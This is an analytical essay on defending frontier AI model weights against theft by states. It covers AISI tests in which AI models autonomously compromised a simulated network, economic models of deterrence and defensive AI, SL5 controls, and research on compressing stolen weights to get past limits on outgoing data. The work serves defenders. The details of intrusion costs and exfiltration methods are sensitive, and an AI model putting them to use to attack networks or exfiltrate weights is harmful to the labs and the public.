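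GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

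Every GPT-6.2 Astra run succeeded, and half of them cost no more than about $168, so the network's effective defence, d, was roughly $168 against this model in these conditions. It was about $429 against GPT-6 Astra, and against GPT-5.6 Sol it was more than AISI spent, though that amount is unknown. So d fell as the models improved, although nobody had weakened the network.

AISI's test range was easier to attack than a laboratory under active defence, for several reasons that Zorz takes from AISI's technical report. The range's machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching them, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. In a real company, a 15-hour attack gives defenders 15 hours to notice the intruder and cut it off. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections, which worked badly on the simulated machines, and the software lacked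 the updates issued since September. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The goal was also narrower than theft, because a thief who controls the research domain still has to find the weights and move terabytes of data out. A well-run laboratory may keep the weights where an administrator's password doesn't give access. The $168 also excludes the cost of developing the model, though that cost is sunk for a state that already has a suitable one.

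Some of the differences would help a real attacker. The range had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which are common ways into real companies. Real networks have misconfigured routers too, and RAND lists incorrect configuration among its attack vectors. AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could all improve on these results. So the $168 is a poor estimate of what it costs to steal a laboratory's weights, but it's good evidence that one expensive part of the theft, skilled work inside a network, has become very cheap.

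Other tests suggest that the collapse is uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Martin adds, however, that as of September nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws.

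AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. Those safeguards may not hold a state back for long, because open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on AISI's easier range, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A 100-million-token test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But AISI cautions that its earlier comparisons do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability.

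Cheaper intrusion can undo a balanced defence. Suppose the company in the three-route example has deterred the state by spending $2 billion, and new models then cut the cost of remote intrusion by 90%. The effective defence on that route falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, and the chance of theft rises from zero to 68%. The defences against insiders and corrupt suppliers are still as strong, but the state no longer needs those routes. To restore deterrence, the company would have to raise network security spending from $0.5 billion to $5 billion, unless its own use of AI made that security cheaper too.

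AI also changes what a state gives up to attempt a theft. A thousand experts working on one target can't work on others, but a state can run more copies of a model as long as it has the chips. Undisclosed flaws, recruited agents and access to suppliers are still scarce, and the state still loses them if the company catches it. As skilled labour gets cheaper, they will probably make up a larger share of the cost of a theft.

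### The Adversarial Discount

A company's natural response is to use AI in its own defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models what happens when the attacker then aims its AI at those defences. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger whatever the company does, which Bono calls amplification, and makes the company's AI less effective, which Bono calls erosion. For example, the attacker invests in evasion if the company is good at detecting intruders, or floods it with alerts if it is good at sorting them. The adversarial discount is the share of the defence's effectiveness lost in this way.

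Let w be the amount of AI the defender uses and z the amount the attacker uses, both on an abstract scale and not in dollars. The chance of a breach is

P = q₀h/(q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δsw))

where q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with z, which is the amplification. The factor δ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI and falls as z rises, which is the erosion. The last quantity, s, measures how much useful information the defence can draw on. The formula is a version of the ratio contest, except that the attacker's effort now appears on both sides of it.

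Bono does not fit the model to data. This illustration assumes q₀ = 50%, s = 1, h = √(1 + z) and δ = 1/(1 + 2z), and compares an attacker that uses no AI with one that uses one unit.

| Defender's AI, w | Chance of breach, no attacker AI | Chance of breach, one unit of attacker AI | Attacker's gain, in percentage points | Gain if there were no erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 59% | 9 | 9 |
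| 1 | 33% | 51% | 18 | 8 |
| 4 | 17% | 38% | 21 | 5 |
| 8 | 10% | 28% | 18 | 4 |
| 40 | 2% | 9% | 7 | 1 |

Defensive AI makes the attacker's AI steadily less useful when there is no erosion. With erosion, the attacker's gain first more than doubles, because there is now a valuable defence to wear down, and it shrinks only when the defence is very strong. The attacker's best response therefore rises and then falls as the defence improves. The same happens in the simple contest, but erosion adds another reason for the rise.

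Whether this makes defensive AI a bad purchase depends on what the attacker's AI costs. Suppose V = $10 billion and a unit of it costs $1.5 billion. Against a company with no defensive AI, the unit would bring the state about $0.9 billion, so the state doesn't buy it and the chance of a breach is 50%. If the company installs one unit of its own, the state's unit becomes worth $1.8 billion. The state then buys it and the chance of a breach rises to 51%, so the company has paid for AI that leaves it slightly more likely to be breached.

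If AI is nearly free for the attacker, the state uses it whatever the company does. The company's first unit of defensive AI then lowers the chance of a breach from 59% to 51%, and each further unit lowers it more. Bono argues that this is the situation today. Defensive AI may once have provoked attackers into adopting AI, but adopting it now costs so little that they would do so anyway. The AISI results make that easy to believe for digital attacks. Under this model, then, a company has no reason to avoid defensive AI, but it has reason to expect less from it than a test against last year's attacks would suggest.

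Bono accepts that a company can reduce the discount by using AI to find and fix its own weaknesses first, but thinks this cannot remove it entirely. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as it finds one, while a company has to fix each flaw without breaking anything, across many systems that must keep running. This is plausible, but the model doesn't determine how much of the discount remains, which is an empirical question.

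The result also assumes that conventional attack effort is fixed inside q₀, so the state can't substitute people for AI. Bono looks for an equilibrium in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's, whereas a laboratory that builds its defences first can allow for the state's reaction. Erosion also has to be gradual, because the model could have several equilibria if defensive AI lost its effectiveness very quickly once an attacker adapted to it. Erosion seems most likely for defences that have to recognise an attack. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building does not become less effective because the attacker has a better model.

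Bono extends the model to a company with many attack surfaces, or separate places where an attacker can try to get in. If the company divides a fixed capacity for analysis among ten surfaces and each team works alone, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with one surface. If half of what the company learns on each surface also helps on the others, the advantage is only about 1.8 times what it would be with one. With full sharing, the number of surfaces no longer affects the ratio between the two sides' effectiveness, but the total risk still grows with each added surface. Ten independent surfaces, each with a 5% chance of a breach, give a 40% chance of at least one breach.

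Sharing information in this way most hinders an attacker who moves through many systems and leaves traces in each. Bono shows that, under certain conditions, enough sharing makes such campaigns unprofitable and pushes the attacker towards simpler attacks on a single surface. An attacker seeking a modest prize might give up, but Bono expects a state seeking a very large one to change its method instead. For a company protecting weights, a better AI detection system could therefore mean fewer elaborate intrusions and more attempts to recruit its staff.

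## Which defences cost the attacker more than the defender

A company has little control over V, so the main way it can make deterrence cheaper is to raise β, the exchange ratio. The earlier examples mostly used β = 5 for all security spending, but some measures provide far less than $5 of effective defence per dollar and others far more.

### Guarding a route and removing it

A state uses the cheapest route that works, so closing a route is worth the difference in cost between that route and the next cheapest. Suppose a state could break in through any of several hundred flaws in software that a company has connected to the internet. Using the easiest flaw would cost $5 million, the next $5.1 million, the one after that $5.2 million, and so on. The cheapest route that doesn't need the connection is through a supplier, at $300 million. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the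 other worked examples below.)

If the company spends $1 million to find and fix the easiest flaw, the state moves on to the next one and pays $0.1 million more, an exchange ratio of 0.1. If the company instead spends $50 million to remove the connection, the state can't use any of the flaws from outside. Its cost rises by $295 million, an exchange ratio of about 6.

Patching known flaws is still necessary, because an attacker can exploit a flaw at almost no cost if a company hasn't applied the available fix. But each patch blocks only one possible route of attack, and new software keeps adding flaws. Nevo notes that leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines of code to secure. AI models are also making new flaws cheaper to find, but removing a cable still blocks any attack through it.

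Estimates of real exchange ratios rest on expert judgement. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running ranked fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights ranked eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, which were mostly guidance and coordination, such as a library of security resources and incident response plans. The experts may think structural defences work well but cost a lot. However, the rankings cover AI security in general and include no dollar figures.

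### Fewer copies and fewer people

A laboratory may keep copies of its weights for research, testing and serving customers, and a thief needs only one of them. If it costs $100 million to guard one site to a given standard, 20 sites cost $2 billion and 5 sites cost $500 million. Cutting the number of sites from 20 to 5 therefore provides the same effective defence for a quarter of the money.

Giving fewer people access to the weights also lowers the chance that a foreign state can find someone willing to help it. If each person has a 0.2% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 86% among 1,000 people and just under 10% among 50. If nobody can copy the weights alone, the state needs two willing people, and the chance of finding two among the 50 is about 0.5%. These figures assume that each person's willingness is independent of the others' and that the state can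 identify the willing ones. The second assumption is generous to the state.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, includes such a two-person rule and requires at least one of the two to come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Most researchers need to use a model but don't need to copy it, so a company can withdraw direct access from many of them without stopping their work. Nevo suggests giving people access through vetted interfaces that limit how much data can pass.

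### Isolation and one-way links

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. Version 0.1 adds requirements to a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. The additions cover ten of the catalogue's control families, from access control to supply chains, but a complete standard would need many more controls.

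Thiergart and colleagues start with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world, where a company would train its models and run them for internal use. Smaller zones inside this network, called Weight Enclaves, hold the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. AI models that carry out research can run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges.

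The buildings meet American government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio emissions, no wireless devices, and double doors that control entry. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

Enclaves protect the weights and also limit the cost of isolation, because the strictest rules apply only to research that needs direct contact with the weights. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and isolation slows the isolated part by 20%, isolating everything costs $2 billion a year in lost work. If only 15% of the research needs direct contact, isolating that part alone costs $0.3 billion a year.

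An air gap leaves some routes open to attackers. RAND's 2024 list of attack vectors includes ways to reach isolated networks, and a company still has to bring in training data, software and equipment. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area and screening it for hidden attacks on AI models, but they concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

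A model that serves outside users cannot be completely cut off, because it has to receive questions and return answers. But the company can send the questions and answers through separate data diodes, which are hardware devices that let data travel in only one direction. An intruder then cannot use the incoming link to carry anything out, and the company can concentrate its checks on the outgoing one.

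RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design uses data diodes, strictly separated parts, and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as its specification requires. Like removing a connection, a proof has an advantage over patching because it can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Proofs are hard to produce for large programs, which is one reason to keep each component small and leave out unneeded features. They also do not protect against altered chips or gaps in the specification.

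### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights take up far more data than a password or a blueprint, so they take longer to steal over a slow connection. A company can physically limit the speed of the link out of the machines that hold the weights, and a thief who relies on that link will need a long time to copy them.

Suppose the weights take up 3.6 terabytes, and a limit on outgoing data lets a thief take out 40 gigabytes a day. The transfer takes 90 days. If the company has a 2% chance of noticing on any given day, the thief has only a 16% chance of finishing unnoticed. Halving the limit doubles the transfer time, which squares that chance and reduces it to under 3%. Few other measures give as much protection for such a simple change, and the limit works even when the thief already controls the machines.

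Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how far a thief could weaken this defence by compressing the weights. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions have to work immediately. A thief can accept much more damage and repair the model afterwards with more training. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief can therefore compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, which could cut the transfer time from months to days.

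At a factor of 32, the 90-day transfer in the example takes less than 3 days, and the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 16% to 94%. To offset this, the company would have to cut the limit from 40 gigabytes a day to 1.25.

The experiments support the direction of this result better than its size. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to about one bit per weight, instead of the usual 16, and then retrained it. It scored 54.9% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed slightly less but retrained on much less data, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. For a model with 70 billion weights, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, but not how well the compressed model worked. The match was very good, which suggests that larger models may be easier to compress.

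Heavily compressing the weights makes them easier to steal but can also make them less valuable to the attacker, because a model that has lost much of its ability may be no better than an open-weight one.

How tight the limit can be depends on what the model produces. In the scenarios that Brown and colleagues use, a person who reads ten pages of text a day receives about 240,000 bits, while one who also gets images, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video receives about 9 billion. A limit that suits the first service would make the second impossible. A company that offers both could keep the language model on machines that send out only text, and generate the images, speech and video on separate machines that don't hold its weights.

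Brown and colleagues also tested ways of altering the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. This worked less well than they had hoped because they found a cheap way to recover a usable layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

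Brown and colleagues judged the third method, forensic watermarking, the most promising because it was effective and required few resources. A watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that can record where and when a copy was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it was still fully readable after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

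A watermark does not make theft harder, so it adds nothing directly to d. A company can use one to identify which site leaked, but only if someone obtains the stolen copy and examines it. That is realistic if a criminal sells or publishes the model, but a state that runs the weights inside its intelligence agency may never give anyone the chance to obtain a copy.

### Verified hardware and vetted staff

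A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want AI chips that protect their own memory even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Such a chip would run only signed code, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, resist physical tampering, and prove its identity before receiving any weights.

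Today's chips do not do all of this. According to the draft standard, memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a secure area in the host computer's processor, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. Designers have to build in such features before production begins, so a company that wants them must ask years ahead. All buyers can then share the cost of the design, so this measure could have a high exchange ratio across the industry even if no single laboratory could justify paying for it.

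Using equipment from different suppliers can also have a high exchange ratio. The draft standard requires connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers. If the second device costs $1 million and the state would have to spend $50 million to compromise its maker, the exchange ratio is 50. The ratio is much lower if the devices share a flaw, or if the state already has someone inside the second manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether even several such devices would secure a long-distance link against a state.

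One proposal sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Everyone would fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form. People at the top two levels would also go through interviews, and the company would talk to their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

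A private company cannot search government intelligence files, so it could miss a candidate already recruited by a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. AI labs have started hiring people with relevant experience, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

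### What the defences cost besides money

Most of these measures get in the way of somebody's work, and that cost belongs in x too.

| Measure | Main cost besides money |
|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Less capacity near customers, and less in reserve if a site fails |
| Fewer people with access | Researchers wait for colleagues or work through a restricted interface |
| Isolated network | No direct use of online tools, and no work from home |
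| Signed software only | No quick experiments on the machines that hold the weights |
| Limit on outgoing data | Less scope for video, and possibly no training across distant sites |
| Verified hardware | Fewer chips to choose from, and years of waiting |
| Deeper vetting | Slower hiring from a smaller pool of candidates |

Under the draft standard, transfers that exceed the limit must leave an enclave on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model at several distant sites infeasible, or require very different methods, such as carrying updates between sites once a day.

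Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, wants laboratories to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can access. Rosen recognises that these measures could slow model development.

Part of the cost of delay comes from falling behind competitors. Nevo describes a race to the bottom, in which a company that invests heavily in security alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If a delay costs a laboratory $1 billion, and $700 million of that is business lost to domestic rivals, a rule that slows all of them equally reduces the cost to about $300 million. A common standard can therefore raise β for every company without changing the technology, although it does not reduce the business lost to competitors abroad.

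How much work is lost to security also depends on what the company is protecting. The inference data centres RAND describes run fixed software, limit connections and admit few people. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit the facility's usefulness, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government department that needs a finished model to answer questions may hardly notice the restrictions, but a research team that changes its code every hour could not work under them.

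### Why protection may come in steps

Gordon and Loeb assumed that each dollar of security helps less than the one before. In a "warm-up" model, spending has no effect until it passes a threshold. Isolation fits the warm-up model, because a company that has removed nine of its ten outside connections has probably paid most of the cost, but a remote attacker can still use the tenth.

Suppose the first $1 billion of security spending achieves nothing, and each dollar after that buys $10 of effective defence. The table shows the results in the simple contest when V = $10 billion and L = $8 billion.

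| Security spending, x | Effective defence, d | Overall exchange ratio, d/x | Chance of theft | Company's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 100% | $8 billion |
| $0.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 100% | $8.5 billion |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 100% | $9 billion |
| $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | 2 | 50% | $5.25 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $5 billion | 3.3 | 29% | $3.8 billion |
| $2 billion | $10 billion | 5 | 0 | $2 billion |

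Deterrence costs $2 billion, as it would with a constant β of 5, but a company that raised its spending gradually would see no benefit from the first $1 billion. It might well conclude that security does not work against states and stop. Below the threshold, a company cannot tell whether its defence is hopeless or only unfinished, so it can infer little about β at SL5 from its experience with moderate security.

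Protection may rise in steps as a company spends more, with most of the gain coming when it completes one of RAND's security levels. Each level combines measures against many routes of attack, and an attacker can use any route that is still open. A company halfway between SL4 and SL5 may have paid for vetted staff and shielded buildings but still use chips that a state can tamper with. It might be little better protected than a company at SL4. If so, a company usually does best to fund a complete level and not part of the next one.

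In practice, the steps are probably less abrupt, since half-finished measures can still stop weaker attackers. The attacker's budget in RAND's scale rises tenfold from SL3 to SL4, then a hundredfold in the last step, from SL4 to SL5.

The threshold depends partly on lead time. A company cannot get a shielded building or a new chip design within a month of discovering that it needs one, so the SL5 Task Force begins with the slowest measures. A laboratory could prepare the buildings and hardware now and delay the restrictions on daily work, which may be the most expensive part, until it has a model that a state would pay a great deal to steal.

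### Where the laboratories stand

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news account of the report. That level of security is enough to protect against routine attacks but not against advanced espionage by a well-resourced state such as China. Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

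Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection has some merit, because an outsider can miss defences that a company does not advertise. But an outsider can also miss weaknesses, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain without showing that it is too low. The newspaper got the ratings from two unnamed people.

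Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the security of model weights. According to Faisal, the company treats sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of undisclosed flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protection. The company adds that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that it is investing heavily to get there. Mehta also reports that Anthropic acknowledged its security was insufficient against such attackers.

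Attackers with far fewer resources than a state have had some success too. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its weights, but weight theft would often start with a break-in.

A company at SL3 but not SL4 might have an effective defence of between $1 million and $10 million, the budgets of the attackers that those two levels are meant to stop. If d is $10 million and V is $3 billion, the middle of the earlier illustrative estimates, a state in the simple contest would spend about $160 million and succeed 94% of the time. Raising d tenfold would lower its chance only to 82%. The operation's cost is the only restraint on the state in this rough calculation, but the result suggests that security at this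 level does not deter a state by itself.

Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and should be required to.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

Nevo thinks SL5 is possible but beyond what companies will do on their own. Nevo proposes a national programme, led from the White House over two to three years, to develop secure hardware and software, better vetting and suitable buildings. It would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. Full-scale facilities would follow, owned by the government and operated with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

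RAND says that its secure inference data centres can be built today with proven technologies. A facility that only runs finished models can accept restrictions that would severely hamper one that develops them. But a company that protects a model only once it is in service leaves it exposed just after training, when it is often worth most to a state.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report doubted that anyone can protect model weights in use against a state that has made stealing them a top priority. A sealed copy in a vault may be safe, but a chip has to read a working model's weights, the model's answers have to leave the building, and people have to repair the machines. Each of these needs gives the attacker a possible way in, and a leading state may have spent decades gaining access to the suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues do not claim certainty, and some of their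 open questions concern these weak points.

Defence could still deter theft even if the sceptics are right that theft will always be possible. A 1% chance of success is worth $100 million to a state that values the weights at $10 billion, but only $10 million to one that values them at $1 billion, and a serious operation against an SL5 facility would probably cost much more than $10 million. To show that defence cannot deter attackers, the sceptics need to show that the remaining chance of success is large or that attempts are cheap.

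The case for SL5 also has a gap, because its exchange ratio, β, is unknown. Suppose a set of facilities costs $30 billion, of which $6 billion is for extra security and the rest would have been spent on buildings and chips anyway. If a state needed just over $1 billion for an even chance of success, β would be about 0.17, and the investment would be worthwhile only for a defender with a great deal to lose. If the state needed $30 billion, β would be 5. Both cases fit the definition of SL5, which sets only a minimum that the defence must reach.

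A pilot facility would provide better evidence. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception of staff. If the attackers recorded what each attempt cost and how far it got, their records would give a first direct estimate of d. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for this kind of top-tier testing second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, but the measurement is still needed.

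## Unknown valuations, several attackers and repeated attempts

Test attacks like these could measure how strong a defence is, but not how much any state wants the weights. A company usually has to set its budget when V could lie anywhere in a wide range. It may also face several attackers at once, and any of them can try again after failing.

### One budget against three attackers

In the simple contest, an attacker gives up once the effective defence, d = βx, reaches its V, so spending x deters every attacker whose V is at most βx. Attackers with a higher V still try, but succeed less often than they would against a weaker defence.

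Suppose β = 5 and three attackers value the weights at $0.1 billion, $1 billion and $20 billion. (These figures, and those in the later examples, are illustrative.)

| Security spending, x | Effective defence, d | Chance of theft, V = $0.1 billion | Chance of theft, V = $1 billion | Chance of theft, V = $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 billion | $0.05 billion | 29% | 78% | 95% |
| $0.02 billion | $0.1 billion | 0 | 68% | 93% |
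| $0.2 billion | $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| $4 billion | $20 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that spends $0.2 billion deters the two weaker attackers. The strongest one spends about $3.5 billion and succeeds about 78% of the time. Deterring it as well would take $4 billion, 20 times as much.

The first $0.2 billion is still worth spending. If each theft costs the company $1.5 billion, it removes about $3.3 billion of expected loss, while the next $3.8 billion would remove only about $1.2 billion. A company that judged its security solely by whether it stopped the strongest state, and could not afford the additional $3.8 billion, would forgo the first $0.2 billion as well.

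The attacker with the highest V would not necessarily do the most harm. A criminal group that would pay only $0.1 billion might sell copies to anyone, whereas a state might keep the model inside one intelligence agency.

Leading laboratories, at SL3 or slightly below, can probably stop the weaker attackers today but not the strongest. Less committed attackers certainly exist. In February 2026, Google reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers to copy its models through their outputs, but no direct attacks on frontier models by the advanced hacking groups that often work for states. The lack of reported direct attacks is weak evidence that states are not trying because, according to RAND (2024), most such groups go undiscovered for years.

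Attackers can also affect one another. Hausken and Bier (2011), in *Defending against multiple different attackers*, show that one very strong attacker can drive out the others by taking so much of an asset that the rest is no longer worth fighting over. The defender then concentrates on the strong attacker alone. This probably matters less for model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original for the next thief. But if the first thief publishes the weights or sells them cheaply, nobody else has much reason to steal them.

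### One attacker with an unknown V

Suppose the company faces only one of the three attackers but doesn't know which. It thinks there is a 50% chance that V is $0.1 billion, a 30% chance of $1 billion and a 20% chance of $20 billion. A theft would cost the company $8 billion.

The best budget is $0.2 billion, which gives an expected total cost of $1.44 billion. An extra dollar removes nearly $7 of expected loss just below that budget, but only 89 cents just above it, because the middle attacker has already given up. The best budget stays at $0.2 billion until the chance of facing the strongest state exceeds about 22%.

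Planning for the average V wastes money here because none of the three possible attackers has that value. The average is $4.35 billion, and deterring an attacker with that value takes $0.87 billion. The last $0.67 billion of that spending deters no additional attacker, and the expected total cost rises to $1.72 billion.

The same applies to the nine illustrative estimates of V given earlier. With β = 5, a budget of $0.2 billion deters the state in four of the nine cases and $2 billion deters it in seven, but deterring it in all nine takes $12 billion.

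### Not knowing which target the attacker prefers

A company may also be unsure which of its assets a state wants most. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) summarises a model of this problem that she developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. The attacker sees how well each asset is protected, multiplies the chance of a successful attack by the asset's value to the attacker, and attacks the asset with the highest result. The defender knows only the probabilities of the possible values.

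In earlier models, defenders generally did best to concentrate on the most attractive targets. Bier objects that a real defender would hedge in case it had guessed wrong. Even a defender that hedges can be right to leave a low-value asset undefended.

Suppose a state has a 10% chance of stealing a company's weights and a 50% chance of stealing its algorithmic secrets. It will go after the weights only if they are worth more than five times as much to it as the secrets. If the company cuts the chance of losing the weights to 5%, they have to be worth more than ten times as much. Better protection for the weights therefore makes an attack on the secrets more likely. Bier shows that an asset can be too secure if protecting it diverts attacks to something whose loss would be worse for the defender.

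The same thing can happen between companies. Bier finds that when each asset has its own defender, the defenders together spend more than a single owner would, because part of each one's spending shifts risk onto the others. This pushes laboratories towards spending too much, while ignoring the harm to outsiders pushes them towards spending too little. At level 3, the second effect seems much larger. But a regulator should not count a laboratory's lower risk as a pure gain if the state will turn to a rival with a similar model instead.

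Bier also concludes that defending individual assets is hopeless when very many are equally attractive, and worthwhile only when the defender can concentrate on a few. Frontier weights are a favourable case for defence because only a few companies hold them.

The model leaves out the attacker's choice of effort. Hausken's *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (2014) adds attack effort but sets it equal to the attacker's resources. The defender knows neither those resources nor the attacker's valuations. As in Hausken's earlier model, the best level of defence rises and then falls as the attacker's resources grow.

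A state's resources can matter as much as its V. Suppose the company knows that V = $20 billion and L = $8 billion, and would therefore pay $4 billion to deter the state. If it then learns that the state cannot spend more than $0.5 billion on the operation, the company's best security budget drops to about $0.8 billion, and it accepts an 11% chance of theft.

### When intelligence is worth more than hardening

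Bier mentions a suggestion that gathering intelligence may sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks. The example with one unknown attacker illustrates this. If the company could learn V before setting its budget, it would spend $0.02 billion, $0.2 billion or $4 billion, whichever was enough to deter that attacker. Its expected total cost would be $0.87 billion, compared with $1.44 billion without the information, so knowing V is worth about $0.57 billion. Spending the same amount on further hardening would reduce the company's expected loss by only about $0.35 billion.

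A report that identified only whether the attacker was the strongest state would be worth about $0.48 billion if it were always right, but about $0.23 billion if it were right nine times out of ten.

Information about V has no value if the company would set the same budget whatever it learned. Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist’s Private Information in Government’s Defensive Resource Allocation*, reach a similar result for a defender who divides a fixed budget among several targets. The information is worth most at intermediate budgets. It is worth nothing if the defender's beliefs already lead to the right allocation, or if the budget is large enough to protect everything.

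In their numerical example, two targets are worth 0.8 and 0.2, and the defender never spends more on a target than it is worth. Suppose the attacker has chosen the more valuable target, but the defender expects an attack on the other and protects that one first. With a budget of 0.1, the defender spends all of it on the wrong target. With 0.5, it misdirects 0.2. With 0.9, it misdirects only 0.1, and with 1 it can protect both targets fully, so knowing the attacker's preference would not change how it spends the budget.

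Nikoofal and Gümüs also consider a defender who does not know how rational the attacker is. A strategic attacker looks at the defences before choosing a target, while a nonstrategic attacker has already chosen one and cannot be deterred, although it still adjusts its effort. Against a strategic attacker, the defender should spread its money so that all the targets it protects are equally attractive. Against a nonstrategic one, it should concentrate its money on the target the attacker prefers. Because these plans differ so much, knowing which type of attacker it faces is usually worth more to the defender than knowing which target a nonstrategic attacker prefers, though in some of their examples the difference almost disappears.

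The equivalent for model weights is a government whose leader has ordered the theft at any price. Suppose a company spends $4 billion to deter a state with V = $20 billion, and the state spends $5 billion on an attack anyway. The attack succeeds 20% of the time, so the defence still does a lot of good. But if the company had known that the state would spend $5 billion regardless, it would have spent only about $1.8 billion and accepted a 35% risk of theft. With L = $8 billion, this would have reduced its expected total cost from $5.6 billion to about $4.7 billion.

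A company can rarely buy such information, because only governments can lawfully spy on other governments. It also needs the information early, because secure facilities take a long time to build.

### Attackers who come back

All of these calculations assume a single operation. If a state mounts a two-year campaign that fails 85% of the time, the company may feel fairly safe. But three such campaigns, if they are independent, succeed at least once with probability

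1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

To keep the risk over those six years at 15%, the company would need each campaign to have about a 95% chance of failing. RAND includes the same warning about repeated attempts with its feasibility scores.

Real campaigns are not independent, because both sides learn. A state that fails still finds out which routes are closed and how the company reacts, and it may keep some of the access it gained. A company that discovers the attempt can close the route and look for others like it. Even if neither side learned, the campaigns' outcomes would be correlated, because they all face the same defence and nobody knows exactly how good it is.

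| Assumption | First campaign | Second, if the first fails | Third, if both fail | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent campaigns | 15% | 15% | 15% | 39% |
| The state learns faster | 15% | 20% | 25% | 49% |
| The company learns faster | 15% | 10% | 5% | 27% |
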